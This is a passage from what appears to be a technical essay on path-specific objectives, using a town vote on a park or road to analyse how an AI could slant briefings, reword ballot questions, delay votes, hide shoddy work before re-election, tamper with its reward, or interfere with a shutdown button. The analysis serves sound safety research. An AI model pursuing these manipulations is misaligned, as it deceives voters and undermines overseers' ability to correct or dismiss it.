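So the AI slants its briefing to prevent protests. It gains nothing from changing the result, but it still makes the park less likely to win. This happens whenever a blocked road lowers its score by more than about 1.7 points. Compliance creates the same incentive as protest. If the score depends on whether residents pay a levy for the new road, the AI gains by making them like roads.

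If the opinions are inside the cut, the AI is scored as if the protests were those that would have followed a neutral briefing. The neutral briefing still scores 6.3, but the slanted one now scores 5.8, so the AI gives the neutral briefing.

This wider cut still leaves the AI an incentive to influence the deliberation. Suppose each public meeting delays the building work and lowers the AI's score by 0.2 points. The AI would gain 0.2 points for every meeting it got the council to cancel, because its score is calculated using the opinions people would have formed if the meeting had taken place. The cut also leaves a useful path open. Someone at the meeting may mention that the plot floods, which would help the AI plan the drainage, so the AI has a reason to let people talk.

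If the objective ignores the AI's influence on the whole deliberation, the AI no longer gains by cancelling a meeting or by running a good one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should lower the barriers to taking part in public discussion, and that developers should judge such systems by whether the discussion is informed and representative. This objective would not reward an AI for doing well by that standard.

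Even the widest cut does not cover the mandate. If the assumed vote is for a park, the AI may still gain by deciding that a lawn with one bench counts as a park. Vague mandates make this easier. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant the views of experts, and some wanted unpopular views. An AI with a mandate to be truthful could pick whichever meaning made it easiest to score well. The designers can include the mandate in the cut, but then someone other than the AI has to choose the interpretation that the score assumes.

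The AI may also be able to bypass the vote. Suppose it can pour asphalt over the plot before polling day, making a park impractical. It then scores 10 whatever the town decides, compared with 7.2 for waiting (ignoring the protests). None of this gain passes through the vote, so none of the three cuts removes it. A path-specific objective removes the reason to influence a vote, but it doesn't make the AI wait for one. The town would need a separate rule that no work starts before the count.

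### Votes that set the score

So far the town's AI has had a fixed scoring rule, and the vote has been one of the events that affect its score. For example, an AI that earns points for a finished road needs the council to approve the budget, and that vote affects its score only through what the money pays for.

A vote can instead set what the AI earns points for. If the town voted on whether to reward the AI for parks or for roads, the diagram would have an arrow directly from the vote to the score. The AI would then gain from the town choosing whichever goal is easiest to meet, whereas in the budget case its goal is fixed and it gains from whichever result helps it meet that goal.

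Some developers have tried letting the public choose an AI's principles. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) cites Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which used principles written by members of the public, and OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which funded 10 teams across 12 countries. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective input should extend beyond training data to a system's objectives and design.

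*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system in which the voters are models, each with a reward function fitted to one human annotator's judgements. This jury votes on the AI's candidate answers, and the developers can easily refit it as people's values change. The paper argues that an AI would find it harder to exploit a jury of reward functions than a single pooled one. This may protect the tally, but it leaves open the path from the AI to the annotators, whose changed values would enter the reward functions at the next refit. The paper's preliminary results suggest that the choice of voting rule can decide the outcome when the jury disagrees, which is a reason to put the counting rule inside the cut.

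Some earlier methods for stopping an agent from tampering with its reward function assume that the function does not affect the rest of the world. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call such a reward function "private" to the agent in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that if it is not private, the agent may want to change it for other reasons, such as to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

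Votes are rarely private in this sense. A vote to reward the AI for roads would also lead the council to release road money, contractors to hire and some homeowners to sell. Even if the designers stopped the AI from gaining through the new scoring rule, it could still gain through the money. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier methods relied on this kind of privacy, which their objective does not need because it leaves the arrows leading out of the delicate state in place. It can therefore cover a vote that sets the score, approves a budget, or does both.

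A path-specific objective does not change other people's incentives to influence the vote. A construction company that wants the AI to prefer roads could still campaign for that result. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that when developers collect people's values as free text, the answers often contain political slogans, and the process is open to lobbying and wedge politics.

### Changing the result without changing the odds

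*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows why it is not always enough to check that the AI cannot change a vote's odds. The paper is about agents that learn what to pursue while already pursuing it, as an AI does when its score depends on a coming vote.

A reward function here is a rule that assigns points to a complete history of what the agent did and observed. A learning process gives the probability of each reward function after each history. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by those probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, from every point in the history, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push the average toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

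A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the reward function, or at least its probabilities, so that the agent can only find out what they are. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each possible environment μ, which don't depend on what the agent does, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the environments. If no such probabilities exist, the process is *influenceable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

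Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the gap with a game of chess. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Either way, it has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white win. But the agent does better by switching, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

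A reworded ballot question can do the same. Suppose the town will vote in spring on whether to reward the AI for a park or for a road, and the AI writes the question in winter. The spring is equally likely to be dry or wet. The town wants a park for shade if the spring is dry, and a road because of the mud if it is wet. But parks are hard to plant in dry ground, and roads are hard to build on wet ground. The AI earns 10 points for completing the rewarded project if the ground suits it, and 6 if not. Park supporters plan to vote "yes" and road supporters "no", and nobody rereads the question. The AI can therefore reverse the result by asking whether to build a road.

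| Spring | What the town wants | Result of the plain question | Result of the swapped question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | park | park, 6 points | road, 10 points |
| Wet | road | road, 6 points | park, 10 points |

The odds of a park are 50% with either question, so the process is unriggable. Yet the AI gains 4 points by swapping the sides, and the town always gets the project it didn't want. An auditor who checked only how often each side won would find nothing wrong. The process is influenceable because the reward function in a dry spring depends on the AI's wording. If the AI knew the spring weather before writing the question, it could decide the result through its wording, and the process would be riggable too.

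In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call a process "uninfluenceable" if its expected output does not depend on the agent's actions. This is closer to Armstrong's definition of "unriggable", and the swapped question would satisfy it.

Real voters may be harder to fool. Missouri's two abortion measures were both called Amendment 3 (Kellogg, 2026, *Missourians reject Amendment 3, keeping abortion legal in the state*), but a "yes" created abortion protections in 2024 and would have ended them in 2026 (Missourinet, 2025, *Missouri court rewrites ballot language for anti-abortion amendment*). The majority went from "yes" to "no", so enough voters noticed the reversal. However, they had a court-corrected summary and an expensive campaign to help them, and voters deciding on a small town's plot of land might have neither.

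Whether a path-specific objective prevents the swap depends on how the designers record the assumed vote. If they record it as "yes" or "no", the AI can still change what "yes" means and earn 10 points instead of 6. If they record it as "park" or "road", using the result that the plain question would have produced, the AI earns 6 points with either wording and has no reason to swap. The UK's Electoral Commission recommended a similar change to a real ballot, replacing the answers "yes" and "no" with "remain" and "leave" (Wired-Gov, *Electoral Commission recommends change to EU Referendum question*, 2015). Its earlier research had found some perceived bias in every yes/no version it tested (quoted in LSE, *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament*).

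Armstrong and colleagues also give a general way to stop an agent from influencing its own goal. An agent that has to maximize whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal, but if the envelope will be filled in an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward. They instead set the goal as the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, which the agent cannot influence. Path-specific objectives use the same idea by replacing the actual vote with the one that would have followed a default action.

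Experiments with a simulated agent suggest that the objective should also ignore the AI's influence on whether and when a vote is held. The agent could ask either of two parents whether its job was to fetch some money, worth 10 points, or a stethoscope, worth 1. Each move took off 0.1 points. In one version both parents would have said "stethoscope", and the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, it gave each goal half weight, so it took the money and scored 4.9 under that weighting. It would have scored −0.1 under the answer it had avoided. An agent using the repair scored 0.9. An AI that can delay a vote it expects to dislike is in a similar position.

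In another version, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, and the agent asked the father because he was nearer. The experiment treated the mother's answer as correct, and by that standard the agent averaged 2.45 points, against 5.0 for an agent that used the repair. Asking the nearer parent is like choosing a convenient electorate for a vote, so the rules on who may vote need the same protection as the wording.

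### When the town votes again

People often vote again on matters that an earlier vote already decided. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it runs. A town that can vote again on the AI's goals has such a process.

Farquhar and colleagues also cut the arrows into the delicate state at every later step. In the town, this includes the arrow from this year's road to next year's vote, so the AI is scored as if next year's voters will not react to the road it builds this year.

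Suppose the road has won the vote, and next year the town will vote on whether to keep the AI for another project worth 8 points. The AI can build a solid road, or save 2 points by building a shoddy one. It can also spend 1 point on a grand opening that distracts voters from the shoddy work. The default action is to build a solid road, after which the town would keep the AI with probability 0.9.

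| Plan | Points this year | Real chance that the town keeps the AI | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid road | 10 | 0.9 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Shoddy road | 12 | 0.4 | 15.2 | 19.2 |
| Shoddy road with a grand opening | 11 | 0.8 | 17.4 | 18.2 |

An ordinary AI builds a shoddy road and holds a grand opening. The path-specific AI's score is calculated with a fixed 0.9 chance of being kept, so it also builds a shoddy road but skips the opening. If grand openings were impossible, the ordinary AI would build a solid road to keep the voters' support, but the path-specific AI would still build a shoddy one.

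The cut prevents the AI from courting voters, hiding its failures before an election or timing its popular projects to fall just before one. It also defeats much of the purpose of elections, because voters can no longer make the AI do better work by threatening to dismiss it. They can still dismiss it, and the AI will still adapt to each result once it is known, as the agent in the barging experiment did.

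Designers can make up for some of the lost voter pressure by changing the score. Taking 3 points off for potholes would make the path-specific AI build the solid road, because the shoddy one would then score 16.2. Potholes are easy to score, but it is much harder to score whether a park is a pleasant place to sit, which is the sort of thing the town might have relied on its voters to judge.

Another problem arises when later votes change what the AI is rewarded for. An AI rewarded for roads this year might be rewarded for parks next year and dig up the roads. Everitt and colleagues analyse this problem in a grid world where an agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds until the agent visits a user, who corrects it. If the agent accounts for the correction but judges the future by its current reward function, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though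 no correction would come, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

If the cut includes next year's vote, an AI that judges the future by this year's reward cannot gain by persuading people to keep favouring roads. But it may still gain by building roads that are expensive to remove, because that changes the building site and not the vote. The town would still be free to choose between parks and roads, but that choice would be worth less and less.

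The one-step method in *MONA* also removes the AI's incentive to influence later votes, but not its incentive to influence the present state and the overseer's approval. If the town gave that approval by vote, the AI would again gain by pleasing the voters, this time in the vote on its current step.

### Who draws the boundary?

Critics could object that choosing which of these variables to cut out is itself a political act, because whoever draws the boundary decides which kinds of influence the AI may benefit from. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice an ethical one but give no procedure for making it.

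The Missouri dispute shows that people can disagree about where a vote begins and ends. Lawmakers who said that voters had misunderstood the 2024 amendment were treating the quality of the deliberation as part of the vote. Their opponents replied that politicians were overturning a result they disliked. There was also a dispute over who could word the question. KCUR reports that a 2025 law let the secretary of state write ballot language up to three times, but the appeals court wrote its own version after his second attempt.

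The objection is right that engineers have no special authority to settle such questions, but it is less convincing as a reason to reject path-specific objectives. A designer who cuts nothing also draws a boundary, one that lets the AI benefit from every kind of influence. A written list of delicate variables at least gives people something definite to challenge. For some parts of the chain, designers could follow existing institutions. Courts and electoral commissions already check the wording of questions, and election law sets who may vote and how officials count the ballots. Public rules give much less guidance on what counts as fair deliberation, so it would mostly be up to the designers whether to cut out opinions or the whole discussion.

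The town could vote on the boundary instead, but the AI would have a stake in that vote because it would determine what the AI is scored on. In the example with the protests, the AI's best score is 6.7 if only the tally is cut out and 6.3 if opinions are cut out too, so it would gain 0.4 points from the narrower boundary. The town could avoid this by settling the boundary before it switches the AI on, when the AI can't influence the choice. If the town later wanted to redraw the boundary while the AI was running, it would have to treat that vote as delicate too.

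## Which vote the AI is told to assume

Wherever the designers draw the boundary, the objective needs an assumed value for everything inside it. The examples so far used the vote that would have followed a neutral briefing, but designers have other options. Any of them can remove the AI's incentive to influence voters, as long as the AI can't affect the assumption, but they differ in how well the AI does its job.

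Suppose the AI has to order materials before polling day, either trees for a park or asphalt for a road. Ordering for the winning option earns 3 points, and ordering for the other earns nothing. (Points for the finished project are not counted here.) If the objective assumes that the park will win with probability 0.7, trees score 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and asphalt scores 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the AI orders trees. If an outdated assumption puts that probability at 0.4, trees score 1.2 and asphalt scores 1.8, so the AI orders asphalt. When the true probability is 0.7, asphalt earns 0.9 points on average, 1.2 less than trees.

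In this example, a wrong assumption causes no loss as long as it favours the option that is actually more likely to win. An assumed chance of 0.51 leads to the same order as 0.7. If the assumption favours the wrong option and the park's true chance is p, the expected loss is 3 × |2p − 1|, which is small when p is near 0.5 and approaches 3 when the result is almost certain.

### Last result, forecast or trusted default

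Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the delicate state. Here z is its present value, s is the present robust state, and z̄ is the value assumed in the objective for the delicate state n steps from now.

- Fixed state: z̄ = z.
- State baseline: z̄ comes from a rule p̂(z̄ | z, s), which the designers write to describe how the delicate state usually changes.
- Policy baseline: z̄ comes from the distribution that would result if a trusted policy π̄ acted from now on, starting from z and s.

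For a vote, a fixed state is the last result, or people's opinions when somebody last measured them. This suits a town that has voted the same way for thirty years. A state baseline is a forecast, which might start from last spring's opinions and allow for the young families who have moved in since. A policy baseline is the vote that would have followed if a trusted system, such as a plain leaflet from the council, had done the AI's job. Farquhar and colleagues call this the most principled option, but it requires a simulation of the town good enough to predict the leaflet's effect on the vote.

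The three can easily disagree. Here the road won the last vote, but the park has been gaining support:

| Assumed vote | Assumed chance of a park | Score for trees | Score for asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state, last result | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fixed state, last spring's opinions | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| State baseline, forecast from last spring | 0.55 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| Policy baseline, neutral briefing | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

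Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in their simulated recommender. The fixed state was the users' original preferences. In the state baseline, each user's preference for their favourite kind of article grew slightly at every step. The policy baseline was a recommender that picked articles at random. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it marginally more, and each added less than 15% to the training time. These results are encouraging for designers who can't build a full simulation, but opinions in a campaign may change in less orderly ways than the preferences in this model.

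A fixed state has a further problem if somebody has already influenced it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him the right material. He doesn't want to see this material beforehand, but he does afterwards. A system that judges everything by Bob's initial preferences will leave him alone if he is a sceptic when it starts. If he is already a believer, it will keep showing him conspiracies, and if he later stops believing them, it will lead him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. It is consistent with the claim that a fixed state removes the control incentive, because they count any departure from what would have happened without the AI as influence, including side effects. But it suggests a problem with telling the AI to assume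 the result of the last vote. If a dishonest campaign won that vote for the road, the AI would go on assuming a road after the townspeople had changed their minds.

A policy baseline lets opinions change, so it needs an account of how they would change on their own. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) would ideally have used the tastes that users would develop if they could see and absorb all content. No such users exist, so they used users who see a random selection instead. The equivalent for the town would be to give each resident a random leaflet, but if a road contractor had printed most of the leaflets, this default would favour the road.

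They also hedged by combining baselines. In a simulation, they trained one recommender on clicks alone, and another on the sum of clicks, the value of its recommendations by users' initial preferences, and their value by the preferences that random content would have produced. The second recommender scored lower than the first on actual engagement (5.28 against 7.49), but higher by initial preferences (6.21 against −0.08) and by the random baseline (4.57 against −1.09). Because the sum still included actual engagement, this method weakens the incentive to change people but doesn't remove it. A town could hedge in a similar way, and still exclude all of the AI's influence on the vote, by averaging over several assumed votes and leaving out the actual one.

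### Earlier proposals as assumed votes

Several older safety proposals are choices among these baselines, although their inventors described them in other terms. Farquhar and colleagues class current-reward optimization, like the frozen model of a user's preferences, as a fixed state. A current-reward agent judges all its simulated futures by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing machines that could rewrite their own code, including their reward functions. Where a vote sets the AI's goal, such an AI would plan according to the goal set by the last vote until a new one replaced it.

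Counterfactual reward, as in the envelope example, is a policy baseline. The agent pursues the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy. This could be serious in a vote. Suppose the AI's honest briefing mentions that the plot turns to mud every winter, so the town votes to reward the AI for building a road. If the safe policy would have left out the mud, and the town would then have chosen a park, the AI keeps working toward a park despite the actual vote.

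As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest designing the AI so that it has no reason to resist changes to how it works out its goal. If the assumed vote starts to cause trouble, the town can then switch the AI to the actual vote.

Counterfactual reward also leaves the agent with an incentive to find out what people would have wanted. This would often be welcome, for example if the agent ran a survey, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might interrogate someone by force to learn their preferences. The objective removes any gain from changing the assumed vote, but it does not restrict how the agent learns what that vote would have been.

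Decoupled approval takes its default from the agent's own policy. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents in a simulated 3D world where they could interfere with the blocks that stored their feedback. At each step, a decoupled agent takes one action and asks for approval of another, drawn independently from the same policy. It learns only from the feedback on the second action. In a door-unlocking task, an ordinary agent tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes. One kind of agent that learned from approval of the action it had just taken tampered in 18%. Its decoupled version tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent whose feedback could not be altered.

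The trick is easiest to see with ratings. Suppose the town's residents rate briefings from 0 to 10, giving a neutral one 7 and a slanted one 5, but hearing a slanted briefing puts them in such a good mood that they add 3 points to whatever they rate next. If the AI asks about the briefing it just gave, it gets 8 for a slanted one and 7 for a neutral one. If it asks about an independently drawn briefing instead, the good mood adds 3 points whether that briefing is neutral or slanted, so a neutral one still rates 2 points higher.

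The proof by Uesato and colleagues relies on this evenness, which they doubt holds in many real settings. It looks especially doubtful for political persuasion, because a briefing slanted toward the road may well make other briefings in favour of the road seem fair. If only slanted briefings get the 3 extra points, their average rating is 5 + 3s, where s is the share of briefings that the AI slants. Once s passes two thirds, this average exceeds 7 and training pushes the AI to slant even more. Decoupling would then work only for an AI that started out slanting less than two thirds of its briefings.

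### When the AI's own policy sets the assumption

Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalizes an idea of Chris Olah's, also takes the assumed value from the agent's own behaviour. Let B be the channel to ignore, C the outcome and U the score. The agent chooses a distribution over actions, which allows it to randomize. To test whether a distribution d is optimal, compare it with every alternative d′ as follows:

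1. Draw an action A from d, and let it determine B.
2. Draw a second action A′ from d′, and let A′ and B together determine C.
3. Average U(C) over many such draws, and call the result v(d′).

The distribution d passes if no d′ gives a higher average than d. Because d appears on both sides of the comparison, the agent has to find a fixed point, a distribution that is still the best choice given the B it produces. Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that one always exists.

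The method works well with the original briefings. If the AI slants, the assumed chance of a park is 0.2, and a neutral briefing scores 9.2 against 8.7 for a slanted one, so slanting fails the test. If the AI is neutral, the assumed chance is 0.7, and a neutral briefing still scores higher, at 7.2 against 6.7. Neutrality is therefore the fixed point, and nobody has to tell the AI which default to use.

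In Taylor's own example, however, no single action passes the test. The AI can shut down at once, press its own shutdown button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (after which people press the button), or destroy the button and make 9 paperclips. If the button stays unpressed, the score is the number of paperclips. If someone presses it, the score is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button and 0 for the other two actions. Shutting down at once leaves the button unpressed, in which case making 10 paperclips would have scored higher. But making 10 paperclips leads people to press the button, in which case shutting down at once would have scored higher. The only fixed point is to shut down at once half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half.

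The formula gives this mixture a score of 5, but its actual score is always 0, because the AI either makes nothing while the button is unpressed or makes paperclips and is then stopped. Both of the actions it rejects would have scored above 0 by interfering with the button. Any objective that ignores a channel has to give up such gains, but this one also has the AI plan for combinations of action and button state that never happen.

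Votes can have the opposite problem, in which the AI's behaviour confirms its own assumption. Suppose people get used to whatever is delivered, so the park wins with probability 0.8 if trees arrive and the road wins with probability 0.8 if asphalt arrives. An AI that orders trees then assumes the park will probably win, which makes trees the right order, and the same reasoning holds for asphalt and the road. Both policies are fixed points. The AI gains nothing from swaying anyone, but the town's decision depends heavily on which fixed point training reaches. An outside default avoids this, because the forecast after a council leaflet doesn't change with the AI's habits. Farquhar and colleagues also have a technical reason to want an outside default. The usual guarantees that training will converge apply only if the assumed value doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

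### Reading the polls without courting the voters

A reader of Taylor's post objected that the AI would ignore signs of what is coming. The objection uses a coin and a button. The coin lands first, where the AI can see it. The AI then makes either a paperclip or a staple, and afterwards someone presses the button if the coin showed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 points if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. (The numbers are only for illustration, and the problem arises whenever the two rewards differ.)

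The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns 2.5 points on average. In Taylor's formula, B comes from a separate draw, in which the coin may fall differently. So even after seeing tails, the AI assigns a one-half chance to the button being pressed. It then expects 1.5 points from a paperclip and 1 from a staple, so it makes paperclips every time. Its actual average is also 1.5, one point less than the sensible policy earns.

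An opinion poll plays the same role in the town example as the coin. If a perfect poll appeared the day before the order was due, an AI that followed it would earn 3 points. An AI that kept assuming a 0.7 chance of a park would order trees regardless and average 2.1. The AI can't change the poll's result by reading it, so it doesn't need to ignore the poll to protect the voters.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, proposes fixing the distribution of B in advance instead of deriving it from the agent's own choices. Commenters pointed out that this can make the problem worse. If the preset assumption is that the AI acts at random, and people never press the button on a random AI, the real AI will be sure that nobody will press it and won't check. One suggested remedy is to update the assumption on everything that has happened so far, including the AI's own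 past actions, but not on the action it is considering.

Another comment, from three years later, describes a way to exploit the formula in the reply. The formula uses what usually happens when B is observed to have a certain value, not what would happen if B were set to that value. In the town, the AI could buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000 points, and arrange to force a road through if the ticket loses. The park then wins only if the ticket wins. With the park's chance fixed at 0.7, the formula gives the AI about 700 points for a nearly worthless ticket, so the AI has a strong reason to interfere with the vote. If the objective instead sets the vote to "park", as an intervention does, the ticket keeps its real odds and is worth a thousandth of a point.

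The version by Farquhar and colleagues sets the vote in this way. It also responds to news, because its three baselines all start from the present state and the AI recalculates at each step. If the park's chance was 0.7 in the first week and is 0.2 after a poll in the second, a new forecast can start from 0.2. Trees now score 0.6 and asphalt 2.4, so an AI that can still change its order does so. Ballots also become part of the present state once people have cast them, and after the count the AI uses the actual result. The agent in the barging experiment adapted to the person in the river for the same reason.

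The rule that the assumed vote must not depend on the AI's action applies to each decision separately. A poll may inform any decision that comes after it, but it must never be used to score a briefing that came before it. When the AI chooses its first-week briefing, the objective scores that choice with a forecast made from first-week opinions, without the second-week poll. When the AI chooses its order in the second week, the poll has already been taken, so it can inform that choice.

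Starting from the present state also helps with a problem described in Taylor's follow-up post, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. The AI in that post counts only unlikely worlds in which a hidden mechanism, rather than a person, decides whether the button goes down, so it treats the button as unrelated to what people intend and will accept bad bets. An AI that assumed a 0.7 chance of a park when the real chance was 0.1 would have the same weakness. If offered a bet that would gain it 2 points if the park won and lose it 3 if the road won, it would expect to gain half a point, but its actual expected loss would be 2.5 points. Forecasting the vote from current opinions would mostly prevent this error.

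The post's other problem remains even when the forecast is good. When the hidden mechanism jams the button, people who tried to press it might turn to bombs, so the AI gains by manipulating them beforehand. Likewise, the town's objective assumes a park in some cases where most residents have come to want a road. The AI would expect these residents to obstruct the park, and might gain by influencing them in advance. Designers can avoid this by making the objective ignore the AI's influence on opinions as well as ballots, and by taking both from the same simulated run, so that when the objective assumes a park, it also assumes residents who wanted one.

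### If opinions form in the discussion

Every baseline requires the town to have, or to have been going to have, some vote for the AI to assume. Theorists of deliberative democracy would question this. Bernard Manin argued in the 1980s that people often come to a public question without settled preferences, and that a decision is legitimate because of the process through which they form their will, not because it matches a will they already had. If nobody in the town has ever thought about the plot, there may be no opinion to hold fixed and no trend to forecast. An AI that held people to their first impressions would also treat the discussion as a disturbance, although on Manin's view the discussion is what makes the decision legitimate.

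AI researchers have run into parts of this objection. Carroll and colleagues list the assumption that fixed preferences exist as one limitation of their work on recommenders. In their later paper about Bob, they add that we can't always determine from the mathematics which preferences deserve authority, because the influence on him can look desirable when the same numbers are given a different story. They conclude that there may be no definitive notion of the best behaviour when preferences change.

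The objection is strong against a fixed state and fairly strong against a forecast, since both rely on earlier opinions. It is much weaker against a policy baseline, which requires only that a meeting under some other moderator would have ended in a vote. Nobody needs to have had an opinion before the first meeting, because people who form their views in discussion would have formed them in that meeting too.

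A deliberative theorist could answer that a vote nobody held, after a meeting nobody attended, has no authority. That is true, but the assumed vote doesn't need any. The real meeting and the real ballots still decide what the town builds, and the hypothetical ones only determine how many points the AI gets for its part in the campaign. For that purpose the assumed vote has to be out of the AI's reach and roughly right, and a vote can be both without being legitimate. (Counterfactual reward is more exposed here, because its hypothetical vote can go on directing the AI after the real one.)

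The remaining objection is that several defaults may be equally neutral and still lead to different votes. The park's chance might be 0.45 if the meeting opens with traffic and 0.7 if it opens with shade, and there may be no fact about which meeting the town "would have" held. The parents experiment by Armstrong and colleagues is a small example. The mother's answer counted as correct because the default policy was to walk straight to her, and a default of walking to the father would have made his answer correct. *Counterfactual control incentives* similarly points out that an instruction to replace a variable with its original value is undefined until someone specifies what else stays the same. For example, if the real discussion taught people that the plot floods, the designers have to decide whether the residents in the assumed vote know it.

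The town can tolerate some of this vagueness. Both meetings leave the AI without a reason to influence voters, and if the designers average the two, the park's chance is 0.575 and the AI orders trees. Residents may also have views about how a meeting should run before they have any about the plot. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that people's "meta-preferences" should limit how far an AI may shift their beliefs and preferences, and a town could use such preferences to pick its default by asking residents about them in advance. Picking a default is harder if the town would have held no meeting without the AI. The designers would then have to choose between a vote by people who had never discussed the question and a vote after a meeting the designers had invented.

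## Separating the vote from what moves with it

After choosing a default, the designers still have to calculate the score. Experiments can't determine it when something that influences the vote also affects the score independently of the vote, as land prices did in the earlier example.

Avin and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. Let X be the action and Y the score. Experiments cannot determine the effect of X on Y along the kept paths if and only if there is some other variable W such that:

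- a kept path runs from X to W
- a kept path runs from W to Y
- a cut path also runs from W to Y.

They call W a recanting witness, because the calculation gives it one value along the kept path and another along the cut path, like a witness who changes their story. The "only if" part assumes that the random factors behind different variables are independent. Without that assumption, experiments may fail even when there is no such W. (Readers who look up the condition in the paper by Farquhar and colleagues will find it with an extra "no", which reverses it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) has it the right way round.)

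Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the robust state after the agent's first step. In the town, this could be the building site after a week of preparatory work. The site affects the AI's score directly, and residents walk past it before they vote. An AI that acts more than once before a vote will therefore usually face this problem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes such effects as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions.

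### Two towns that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose the plans for the park and the road are both complicated, and the public ends up understanding only one proposal, K. People vote for the proposal they understand, so the vote V equals K. The AI scores 1 if the public understands the winning proposal and 0 if not, perhaps because construction goes more smoothly when residents know what to expect.

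```
briefing → K → V → score
           K → score
```

The AI can hand out a leaflet, which is the default, or give a talk. After either one, K is equally likely to be the park or the road. The AI's actual score is always 1, because people understand whatever they voted for.

The path-specific objective cuts the arrow from K to V and assumes the vote that would have followed the leaflet. K is then a recanting witness. To score the talk, the designers have to compare what the public understands after the talk with what the same public would have understood after the leaflet. Here are two towns in which the answers differ, with a coin standing for all the random factors:

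| Coin | K after the leaflet, both towns | K after the talk, steady town | K after the talk, contrary town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | park | park | road |
| Tails | road | road | park |
| Path-specific score of the talk | | 1 | 0 |

In the steady town, the public would understand the same proposal after either briefing, so the talk scores 1. In the contrary town, the public would always understand the other proposal, so the talk scores 0.

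No experiment can distinguish steady towns from contrary ones. If researchers gave the leaflet to a hundred towns of each kind, about half of each group would choose the park, and the same would happen with the talk. If the council decreed the result, the public would understand it half the time in either kind of town. Giving one town both briefings doesn't help, because its residents have already heard the first when they get the second. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, notes that no experiment can show the same person both treated and untreated unless researchers can return that person to their earlier state. A drug may wash out of a patient's body after a few weeks, but residents may not forget a leaflet.

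Avin and colleagues use a similar pair of models in their proof. In both models, a result occurs with probability 2/3 without a treatment and 1/3 with it. The treatment changes the result in every case in the first model, but in only a third of cases in the second. No experiment can distinguish the two models, yet a path-specific probability built on them is 1 in the first and 5/6 in the second.

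The difference can affect what the AI should do. If the talk saves 0.3 points, it scores 1.3 in the steady town and 0.3 in the contrary town, compared with 1 for the leaflet. The AI should therefore give the talk in the steady town and hand out the leaflet in the contrary one.

The designers learn more from experiments when the result is lopsided. Suppose the public understands the park with probability 0.9 after either briefing. The two briefings can then lead to different proposals in at most 20% of cases, so the talk scores at least 0.8 before counting the saving and at least 1.1 after. The talk is the better choice in any such town, even though its exact score is unknown. The problem is worst for close votes, which are also the ones an AI could most easily tip.

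Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception. Suppose the AI instead earned 2 points if the public understood the road, plus 3 points if the road won. The talk would score 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 in both towns, because averages are enough when the two parts of the score are added together. But the assumed vote then contributes 1.5 points whatever the AI does, so the AI can ignore it. An AI that is supposed to carry out the town's decision needs a score that depends on how well its work fits the vote, and that kind of score can't be calculated from averages alone.

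Even a diagram with no recanting witness relies on an untestable assumption. Pearl's formula for the neutral and slanted briefings required the random factors behind the vote and the score to be independent. Shpitser explains that an assumption like this concerns two conditions at once. In the town, the vote that would have followed a neutral briefing must be independent of the score the AI would get from a given result after a slanted one. No town is ever in both conditions, so no data can confirm this.

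Effects are even harder to determine when the AI adapts the briefing to what it learns about the town. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* shows that we can determine the effects of such adaptive policies from data in strictly fewer cases than the effects of fixed actions.

### Rerunning the same draws

In a simulation, the programmers can put the same town through both briefings:

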